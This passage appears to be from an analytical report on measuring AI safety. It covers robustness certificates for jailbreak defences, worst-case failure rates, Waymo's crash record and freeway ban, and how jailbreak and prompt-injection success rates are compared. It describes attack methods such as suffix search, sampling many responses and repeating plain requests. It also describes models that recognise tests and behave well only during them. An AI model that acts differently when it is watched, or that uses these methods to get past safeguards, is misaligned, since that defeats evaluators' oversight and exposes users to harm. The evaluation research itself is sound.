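The new method performed best under random changes and lost little ordinary accuracy, but the search still found an error for almost every image. In a simplified model, Robey and colleagues prove that the loss of accuracy vanishes in high dimensions for any ρ above zero, but not for ρ = 0.

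The √d factor helps explain why this kind of robustness is so easy to achieve. In 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier is right on at least 99% of changes of length up to ε if the boundary is at least about 0.04ε away. Reducing the tolerated error rate to one in a billion increases that distance to only about 0.11ε.

### Certificates for language models

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines smoothing generally enough to allow noise that isn't Gaussian, but a guarantee still needs a stated noise distribution and a measure of distance. Text has no built-in choice for either, because words can't be changed by small numerical amounts. *AdaptDel* (2025) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) therefore use random token deletion as the noise. The second paper measures distance by the number of tokens an attacker inserts, deletes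 or replaces.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The system hides a random part of the user's request, checks whether the model refuses, and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. The paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 changed tokens when 70% of the tokens are visible. But at this setting, a single changed token is visible in 70% of the votes. In the worst case it flips all of those votes, which is enough to change the majority, so no certificate is possible without further assumptions about the model.

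The paper's proof leads to the same conclusion. It requires the winning side's lead, as a share of the votes, to exceed 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the chance that every changed token is hidden. For one changed token this threshold is 1.4, but a lead cannot exceed 1, so the condition cannot be met. The theorem states a weaker condition that doesn't match its proof, and even that condition would allow at most seven changed tokens with the paper's 100,000 samples.

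Hiding 90% of a long request could give a valid certificate for up to six changed tokens, because 0.9⁶ is just over one half. But at that setting, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU was only 34.2%, compared with 68.3% when the system hid 10%. Cheng and colleagues also found that their defence cut the success rate of a gradient-based attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, which is useful evidence from a search but not a certificate.

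Even a valid certificate of this kind covers only a narrow set of prompts. An attacker can reword a request so that most of its tokens change but its meaning doesn't, while adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning. It is even harder to define a useful distance between two web pages or two sets of tool results that an agent might read.

Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attacker's added text always stops working once at least k of its characters change (*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, 2025). In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. The success rate of attacks fell exponentially as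 more characters changed but did not reach zero. In one case, the fitted curve levelled off at 1.3%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra propose assuming instead that such attacks fail with probability at least 1 − ε, and estimating ε from tests. This is more realistic, but it makes the result an average-case claim about attacks like the ones tested. They also assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

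Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, prove that a majority vote over N altered copies of a prompt produces a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy does so with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With ten copies and ε = 0.05, the theorem requires that each copy already draw a refusal 89% of the time. It shows how voting strengthens a defence that usually works, but not whether the defence will usually work against a new attack.

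Researchers don't need a distance if they fix the prompt and bound the probability of a bad response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response by one token and checks each complete response. Suppose the complete responses that follow a rule have a total probability of 90%, and those that break it have 2%. The other 8% belongs to unfinished responses, which could still follow or break the rule, so the probability of breaking it is between 2% and 10%. These limits are certain unless the judge makes errors.

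Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled adversarial system prompts from a stated distribution and used these limits to classify them. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the distribution were risky, meaning the probability of a violation exceeded a chosen threshold. This held for all five models and all three tasks they tested.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, steer a search towards harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful response even if the steering works badly, so it can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt but not that it is safe.

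Some recent certificates are average-case claims. *C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds a model's expected risk as scored by another model, so its guarantee depends on how well that second model recognises harm. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error of the judge itself. That bound holds only while the prompts come from the distribution used for certification and the system answering them stays the same, so changing the system prompt means recomputing the certificate.

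## When test conditions differ from use

A failure rate measured in a test applies in use only if inputs occur with roughly the same probabilities in both. Testers rarely know whether this will be true, but they can allow for the uncertainty by calculating the highest failure rate that any input distribution close to the tested one could produce.

### The worst average near the tested distribution

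Let P be the distribution that a tester sampled and F the failure set, so that P(F) is the tested failure probability. The tester chooses a set of distributions around P, known as an ambiguity set, to represent the conditions that the system might meet. The robust failure rate is then

max of Q(F) over all distributions Q in the set

The study of such quantities is called distributionally robust optimisation because researchers mostly use them to choose the design or decision whose worst average is best.

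The robust failure rate is a maximum over distributions, not individual inputs. The worst input fails whenever F has any members, but the robust failure rate reaches 100% only if the set of distributions includes one that puts all its probability on failing inputs, and a small set usually does not. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes for a common type of set, whose size depends on a radius. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the tested distribution, so the maximum is the ordinary average. When the radius is large enough, the set includes every distribution that always produces the same input, so the maximum is the result for the worst input.

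Suppose a system failed in 0.1% of tests, with no sampling error. The robust failure rate depends on how the tester measures closeness to P.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. With a radius of 0.05, Q(F) can exceed P(F) by at most five percentage points, so the robust failure rate is 5.1%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) relates the set of distributions within this radius to a statistical model in which part of a sample comes from an arbitrary other source. If 5% of inputs came from attackers who always succeed and the rest failed at the tested rate, the overall failure rate would also be about 5.1%.

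A likelihood-ratio set instead limits how much more likely any input can become. If no input can become more than 100 times as likely as in the test, a test failure rate of 0.1% gives a robust failure rate of 100 × 0.1% = 10%. This is also the failure rate among the worst 1% of test cases, since that group contains all the failures, which are 0.1% of test cases.

Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) when x is drawn from Q, and its unit is the nat. The worst distribution within a given radius makes all failing inputs likelier by one factor and all safe inputs less likely by another. The robust failure rate q is therefore the larger solution of

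q ln(q/0.001) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.999) = 0.05

for a radius of 0.05 nats, which gives about 2.3%.

In the ten-switch system, the small change of turning each switch on 55% of the time instead of 50% moves the distribution by 0.05 nats and raises the failure probability from 0.10% to 0.25%. The worst distribution at the same distance raises it to about 2.3%, because it concentrates the change on the one failing setting. A robust failure rate can therefore be much higher than the rate under a realistic change of the same size.

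### Choosing the radius

Changing the radius by a factor of ten has a large effect on all three results:

| Type of set | A tenth of the radius | Radius in the example | Ten times the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (0.005, 0.05, 0.5) | 0.6% | 5.1% | 50.1% |
| Likelihood ratio (10, 100, 1,000) | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Kullback-Leibler (0.005, 0.05, 0.5 nats) | 0.56% | 2.3% | 13% |

Better test results may help much less. If the tested rate fell tenfold, from 0.1% to 0.01%, the likelihood-ratio figure would also fall tenfold, but the total variation figure would fall only from 5.1% to 5.01%, and the Kullback-Leibler figure from 2.3% to 1.3%.

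The worst average is especially sensitive to the radius when failures are rare. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) studies how fast this average grows as the radius increases from zero. For Kullback-Leibler divergence and similar measures, the initial growth is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome. A failure with probability 0.001 has a standard deviation of about 0.032, which is 32 times its mean. For a failure with probability one in a million, the standard deviation is 1,000 times the mean.

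The allowed failure rate also depends on the direction of the divergence. Averaging ln(p(x)/q(x)) over P gives a measure that *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists as Burg entropy. With the same radius of 0.05 nats, this measure allows a failure rate of 5.4% instead of 2.3%.

If the outcome is an amount of damage, a total variation set can allow a very high average. Suppose the average damage in tests is $1 and the worst possible damage is $1 million. With a radius of 0.05, Q can put an extra 5% of its probability on the worst input, which raises the average to about $50,000.

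Testers usually choose the radius instead of measuring it. Statistical theory can suggest a radius that covers the error from estimating P with a limited sample. *Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control for High-Dimensional Systems* (2021) relies on a safety guarantee of this kind. But a sample from P, however large, cannot show how far conditions will later move away from P. A robust failure rate of 5.1% is therefore conditional on the radius of 0.05, and its credibility depends on the reason for choosing that radius.

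### Inputs that the test could not produce

Some sets leave out inputs that could not have arisen in the test. In a likelihood-ratio set, an input with zero probability in the test still has zero probability, because multiplying zero by any ratio gives zero. A Kullback-Leibler set excludes any Q that can produce an input P cannot, because the divergence is then infinite. If no failing input could have arisen in the test, both sets therefore give a robust failure rate of zero, whatever the radius.

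A system in use may meet conditions that its test data does not include. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. Neither its crash record nor its comparison with human drivers includes driving in snow, and reweighting the recorded miles could not add any.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports that most of the literature uses a restricted version of total variation sets, which excludes inputs that P cannot produce. Without that restriction, a radius of 0.05 allows a failure rate of 5% even if the probability of failure under P was zero, provided that a failing input exists.

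A limit on Wasserstein distance allows Q to include inputs that were not in the test. Turning P into Q means moving probability between inputs. Each move counts as the amount of probability times the distance it moves, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns P into Q. Suppose an image classifier never fails in a test, but the nearest failing image to each test image is 0.2 away. A radius of 0.01 allows 5% of the probability to move to failing images, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the robust failure rate is 5%. With a radius of 0.2, it is 100%.

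*Distributionally Robust Surrogate Optimal Control* uses Wasserstein distance partly on the grounds that the divergence between distributions covering different inputs is infinite. This holds for Kullback-Leibler divergence when Q has the extra inputs, but total variation distance never exceeds 1. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* argues more broadly that Kullback-Leibler sets leave out too many relevant distributions. Burg entropy allows new inputs, but the worst distribution then depends heavily on which inputs the analyst lists as possible. In a numerical comparison with Burg entropy, the Wasserstein set gave the more realistic worst distribution.

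Wasserstein distance is also hard to apply to language models because text has no agreed measure of distance. Even for images, the calculation requires the distance from the tested inputs to the nearest failures, which neither random testing nor search can establish.

### Safety benchmarks and ordinary queries

Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* measures part of the gap between tests and use for language models. It compares two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. It scores the similarity of prompts by their wording and, separately, by their meaning as represented by a neural network.

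| Average similarity | By words | By neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Between benchmark prompts | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between benchmark prompts and user queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

Benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. The users' queries may also have little in common with one another, which could explain part of this gap.

Kaur also measured distances between the collections as wholes. The benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.020 from ordinary use and 0.014 to 0.022 from each other. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region and do not jointly represent use. The distances support the claim that they do not represent use better than the claim that they are narrow and partly redundant. Two largely redundant benchmarks should be closer to each other than to ordinary queries, and these were about equally far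 from both.

None of these numbers can serve as the radius in a robust failure rate without more information. A distance of 0.014 between collections might be harmless if the failures are far from the benchmark prompts, or serious if they are close.

LMSYS-Chat-1M mainly represents ordinary use, so the comparison also does not show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Deployed models also receive deliberate attacks, including requests in code, in other languages or disguised as role-play. A benchmark of harmful requests could be far from ordinary queries but close to these attacks, as its designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and considers building one more important than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

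If use is a mixture of ordinary queries and attacks, each part needs its own evidence. Suppose that 1% of prompts are attacks, that attacks succeed 40% of the time, and that ordinary queries lead to failure 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then about 0.5%, and attacks cause four fifths of the failures. A test on ordinary queries alone would miss most of the risk, while a test on attacks alone would overstate the failure rate about 80-fold. Under Kaur's proposed reporting template, evaluators would therefore state the distance from their test to each part of the mixture.

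### Models that recognise tests

A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The test then measures behaviour under conditions that don't arise in use, even if the requests are realistic.

In OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event, so the distance between the evaluations and real conversations is at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.94. The set of all distributions within that distance of the evaluations allows a failure rate of at least about 94%, however good the test results are.

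A test with no failures can also be weaker evidence when the model recognises test prompts. Suppose a model recognises 98.9% of test prompts and never fails on those. Only the other 1.1% are informative. If the model passes all 520 prompts in a benchmark, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57% for test prompts in general, but about 52% (0.57% / 0.011) for prompts it takes to be real.

This is an illustration, not an estimate for GPT-5.2, because OpenAI asked the model to classify the conversations. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may behave the same way even when it does.

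GPT-5.2 labelled OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones. That removes one reason to doubt the simulations, but the two distributions may still differ substantially, and one of the study's forecasts was still wrong by a factor of 21.

More tests may not solve the problem. Kaur points out that if a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, that policy limits how much information all the tests together can provide. Suppose an unsafe model has a 90% chance of noticing an evaluation at the start, and behaves well throughout if it does. A clean result is then at least 90% as likely from this model as from a safe one, so it reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by at most 10%, however many prompts the evaluation has.

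Adding prompts helps if the model has to recognise each one separately as a test. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each of 520 prompts and fails every prompt it doesn't recognise, it passes them all only about 0.5% of the time. When prompts share the features that give a test away, changing those features can help more than adding prompts that also have them.

Searches also provide weaker evidence when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a search succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A search that finds no failure then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. If unsafe models recognise half of the searches and behave well during those, the success rate on unsafe models falls to 45% and the evidence falls to 0.71 bits.

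### Driverless cars on city streets

Driverless cars have a long record of actual use, but it covers some conditions much better than others. In 2016 RAND, a research organisation, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. This is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence, given a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

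Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but Waymo says it is still too few for a statistically significant comparison of fatalities in the areas where it operates. Waymo also combines miles from different versions of its software and hardware, so its record is an average over past and current versions.

Crashes with injuries are common enough to compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo reports about 180 of them, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company counts crashes regardless of fault.

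| Area | Waymo's miles, in millions | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The overall figure depends partly on an adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that Waymo estimates people do not report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. Neither issue is likely to account for such a large difference.

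The table also supports a modest robust claim. If the rate in each area stayed the same, Waymo would have at most 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, the rate in Los Angeles, however it redistributed its miles among the five areas. This limit is the worst average over a set of distributions, but the set is defined by the recorded areas instead of a chosen radius.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers does not extend to freeways. The human benchmarks exclude them, and Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

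### The freeway restriction

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had apparently tried to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. A DMV spokesperson cited an imminent hazard from "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working.

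The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May, and Waymo had recalled thousands of cars over the problem (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The November incidents showed that these measures had not fully worked.

Waymo stressed that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), but it still paused freeway driving in its other markets. Its cars had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

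Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over manual traffic control (*Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, Claims Journal, 2026). They covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

The 82% reduction and the restriction can both be sound because they concern different roads and different events. The reduction is an average over city streets, and it covers only crashes with injuries. A car that enters a construction zone without hitting anyone is not counted, even if workers have to jump out of the way.

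Including freeways in the average would not necessarily have revealed the hazard either. Suppose cars meet a closure once every 100,000 miles, enter one in ten of them, and injure someone in one in 100 of those entries. Over 271 million miles, they would enter about 270 closures but cause only about three more injury crashes. The overall reduction would still be 82%, even though one in ten cars that reached a closure would drive into the area where people were working.

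The absence of injuries is also weak evidence that entering a closure is harmless. Even if the three entries on Route 101 were independent, the zero-failure bound would allow an injury probability of up to 63% per entry. They were probably not independent, because the cars share software, and an error that leads one car into a closure can lead others in too.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* treats road types separately. A company that wants to add a type of road to its permit must submit an updated safety case and drive at least 25,000 test miles. Driving that distance without a failure would only bound the failure rate at about one per 8,300 miles, so most of the evidence has to come from the rest of the safety case. The DMV normally gives 30 days' notice before restricting a permit over an unreasonable risk, but it can act at once on an imminent hazard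 and can limit the restriction to certain types of road.

This made it possible to remove the hazard without stopping the service on city streets, where the evidence of a benefit is strong. But if Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the restriction could cause more injuries than it prevents by moving passengers into human-driven cars. Nobody can yet estimate this from Waymo's published comparison, because it excludes freeways.

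The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied that Waymo has fixed the problem. The most relevant evidence would come from encounters with closures. Waymo would need 299 independent encounters without an entry to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1% of the closures they encounter. Millions of miles on open freeway could not replace those encounters.

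## Attack success rates and why they are hard to compare

The results of attacks on language models depend on what the tester counts, just as Waymo's record looks different per mile than per encounter with a closure. Developers usually summarise these results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieved according to a judge. The judge can be a person, a rule or another model. Two rates that look comparable can measure quite different things.

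### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. This probability, the estimand, has no definite value until the tester has fixed four things:

- the goals, meaning the distribution that the harmful requests come from
- the conditions, such as the system's settings and what the attacker knows and can spend
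- the number of attempts at each goal, and the rule for combining them into one result
- the definition of success

A comparison of two attack success rates is sound only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and each estimate is accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that would be uninformative however many patients took part.

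Confidence intervals do not help with either requirement, because they cover only sampling error, which can also be large. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%.

Badly chosen prompts can make a model look unsafe. One large comparison of attack methods used 160 prompts that were supposed to violate developers' usage policies, and the tested models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. But one of the prompts only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that complying with one would clearly violate it, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

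Small differences in test conditions also change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an attack that searches for text to append to a harmful prompt, on the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Reasonable choices of prompt format, token filter and numerical precision gave success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system prompt lowered the rate to 47%.

### One response against 392

*Comparison requires valid measurement* takes as its main example a published claim that an attack called Generation Exploitation had a higher success rate than GCG (89% versus 31%) on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023. Generation Exploitation does not change the prompt. It varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Its developers tried 49 settings and sampled eight responses under each, for a total of 392 responses per prompt. A scoring model then selected the most harmful-looking response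 for the judge to evaluate. For GCG, the judge was given only one response per prompt.

If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The 89% therefore estimates how often the best of 392 responses succeeds, while GCG's 31% estimates how often a single response does. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings. Since 20% is lower than GCG's 31%, the ranking might reverse if each method got one response, although the two figures come from different experiments.

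They suggest a fairer comparison that also counts GCG as successful if any of 392 attempts succeeds, using prompts from the 500 steps of its search. The effort would still be unequal. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG with its default settings runs the network 256,000 times per goal before the final response. They recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate and comparing methods on the other. The right budget depends on the attacker. Sampling many responses may take little compute, but a provider can more easily notice a stream of nearly identical requests.

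Repeating a plain request is a strong attack on some models. The comparison with 160 prompts gave each of 17 attack methods about 50 attempts per goal but gave the unaltered prompts only one. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered prompts 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes responses unusually random, and reached a success rate of 0.83. The best published method had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6. Different judges scored the two sets of results, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. Many of the prompts were also fairly harmless. Still, the result casts doubt on whether most of the 17 methods work better than repeating the request on this old model.

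### Equal averages, unequal risks

In the repeated experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, making the responses more random hardly changed the success rate of a single response, but it considerably raised the success rate of the best of 49 responses. The model became less likely to comply with many of the prompts it had often complied with, while many prompts that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success.

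Suppose an attacker pursues the same 100 harmful goals on two systems. On system A, each attempt at any goal has a 2% chance of success. On system B, attempts at two of the goals always succeed and attempts at the other 98 always fail.

| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved on A | Goals achieved on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

If B had five such goals instead of two, it would look worse than A on one attempt (5% against 2%) but better from three attempts on.

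B is safer against an attacker who persists with one particular goal, unless that goal is one of the two that always succeed. An attacker who would settle for any failure does slightly better against B, because trying the goals in random order takes about 34 attempts on average to find a failure on B, compared with 50 on A. However, B's developer has only two problems to fix.

If goal i has a chance pᵢ of success on each independent attempt, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over the goals. This average lies between the single-attempt rate m and 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ, which it reaches when all goals are equally risky. With m = 2% and k = 100, the range is 2% to 87%. A published single-attempt rate therefore gives very little information about what a persistent attacker can achieve.

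Published results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read. Strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, whatever the attacker's goal, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The model was therefore much more vulnerable on some goals than on others, and the attacks failed on over a third of the goals even after 100 attempts.

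Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's published report on the model's tests) gives nearly equal average attack success rates for two kinds of task, but the successes were spread very differently across scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 successes across 13 of 40 scenarios. In tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen, 0.54% succeeded, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from one of 14 scenarios.

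### Judges that err differently on different systems

Even with the same goals, conditions and attempts, two rates can differ because the judge makes different mistakes. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is then

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which half of all attacks succeed, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply the following error rates:

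| | Real successes recognised (t) | Failed attacks counted as successes (f) | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 76% | 16% | 0.46 |
| Second system | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |

A developer who knows t and f for each system can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

This gives 0.5 for both systems. But testers rarely measure a judge's errors separately for each system, and an overall accuracy of 80% is not enough to make the correction.

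Changing the judge can change which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on about 5.3 million responses and found that the measured attack success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

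A judge's false positives accumulate over attempts, as they do in estimates of rare failures, so Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the apparent successes of many-attempt attacks by hand.

### What the coin flip means

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit of judges in which people labelled 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. The judges did only slightly better than chance, but how bad that is depends on how the researchers chose the responses.

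The researchers first ran a judge called StrongREJECT on all the responses and had people label only those it flagged as harmful. The labellers considered 1,437 of these harmful. The paper gives this group as 78% of the total, but it is 22%. To test four other judges, the researchers then took 2,746 of the labelled responses, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four judges were not much better than that.

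The test therefore left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses, and 9,000 are refusals that every judge classifies correctly. StrongREJECT flags the other 1,000, of which 220 are harmful. A second judge that guesses at random on those 1,000 is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 responses, or 95%. But it counts about 500 as successes, giving a success rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%. A judge can thus be accurate on most responses, as earlier validation studies found, and still give a success rate more than double the true one.

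The errors also changed the ranking of attacks. Best-of-N makes random changes to a prompt and samples up to 10,000 responses. In one comparison, it fell from the highest success rate to the lowest when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful.

That correction is rough. If an attack produces ten flagged responses for one goal and each has an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is about 92%. Judges may repeat a mistake on similar responses, so the true figure is probably between 22% and 92%. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per goal instead of stopping at the first.

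The audit also could not measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT had missed, because no one reviewed the responses it had classified as harmless. The audit gives good evidence that false positives inflate success rates, but some true rates could still be higher than the corrected ones.

Adding judges may not solve the problem, since the four judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. The researchers also offer a benchmark limited to the 41 goals on which judges did best, which raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%. This makes the results more reliable but changes what the benchmark measures. If judges recognise subtle propaganda less reliably than explicit violence, a benchmark of easily judged goals will contain fewer goals involving subtle propaganda.

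### Rates by number of attempts in system cards

Developers differ in how much they publish about repeated attempts. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 showed how prompt injection success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI's for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google and Meta didn't report how success grew with repeated attempts either.

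Attack success rates can rise sharply with the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A single rate for the model would have hidden both the effect of repeated attempts and the difference between environments.

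The number of attempts also affects how large the gap between two models looks. In the July card, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark of hidden instructions from Gray Swan, a security company. The success rate for a single attempt was 0.2% against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 16 times as high. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0% and 20.0%, a tenfold difference.

The three GPT-5.6 models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests from their order on that benchmark. The figures in the second column come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

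| Model | OpenAI's tests, average success rate | Gray Swan's benchmark, success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Both columns concern instructions hidden in material the model reads. The attacks, environments and number of attempts all differ, so the published figures do not show which of these reversed the order. The differences in OpenAI's tests are also small.

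A model's attack success rate can change between system cards even when the model does not. Opus 5's rate for 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. In the meantime, Gray Swan's benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests now included some of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, which is about a fifth of Opus 5's rate under the September protocol but half of its July rate.

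The September card also reports results for two versions of the automated attacker in coding tasks, with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. Probes are a safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions.

| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
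|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 56.87%, 38 | 12.80%, 36 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 | 86.87%, 40 | 34.09%, 39 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 90.93%, 40 | 18.21%, 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 19.47%, 36 | 15.76%, 35 |

Opus 5 does better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but worse against the stronger one. With probes, Fable 5.1 has the lowest share of successful attempts, as Anthropic points out, but Sonnet 5 has the fewest broken scenarios. Sonnet 5's lead depends on one scenario out of 40 and could easily be chance.

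On Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 90.93% to 18.21%, yet the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios. Probes would greatly reduce the damage from an attacker who gets one attempt, but would do little against one who can make 200 unnoticed. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't make repeated attempts or practise on the exact scenario. If so, the share of successful attempts is closer to the risk in use than the share of scenarios broken, but this depends on how well providers detect repeated attacks.

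It can also be unclear which system a rate describes. When a classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk in a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and all the successful attacks came from the older model's responses. The 56.87% rate therefore describes the product fairly, but not Fable 5.1 alone. The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to no successful attacks, but the classifier selected them, so they do not show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the rest.

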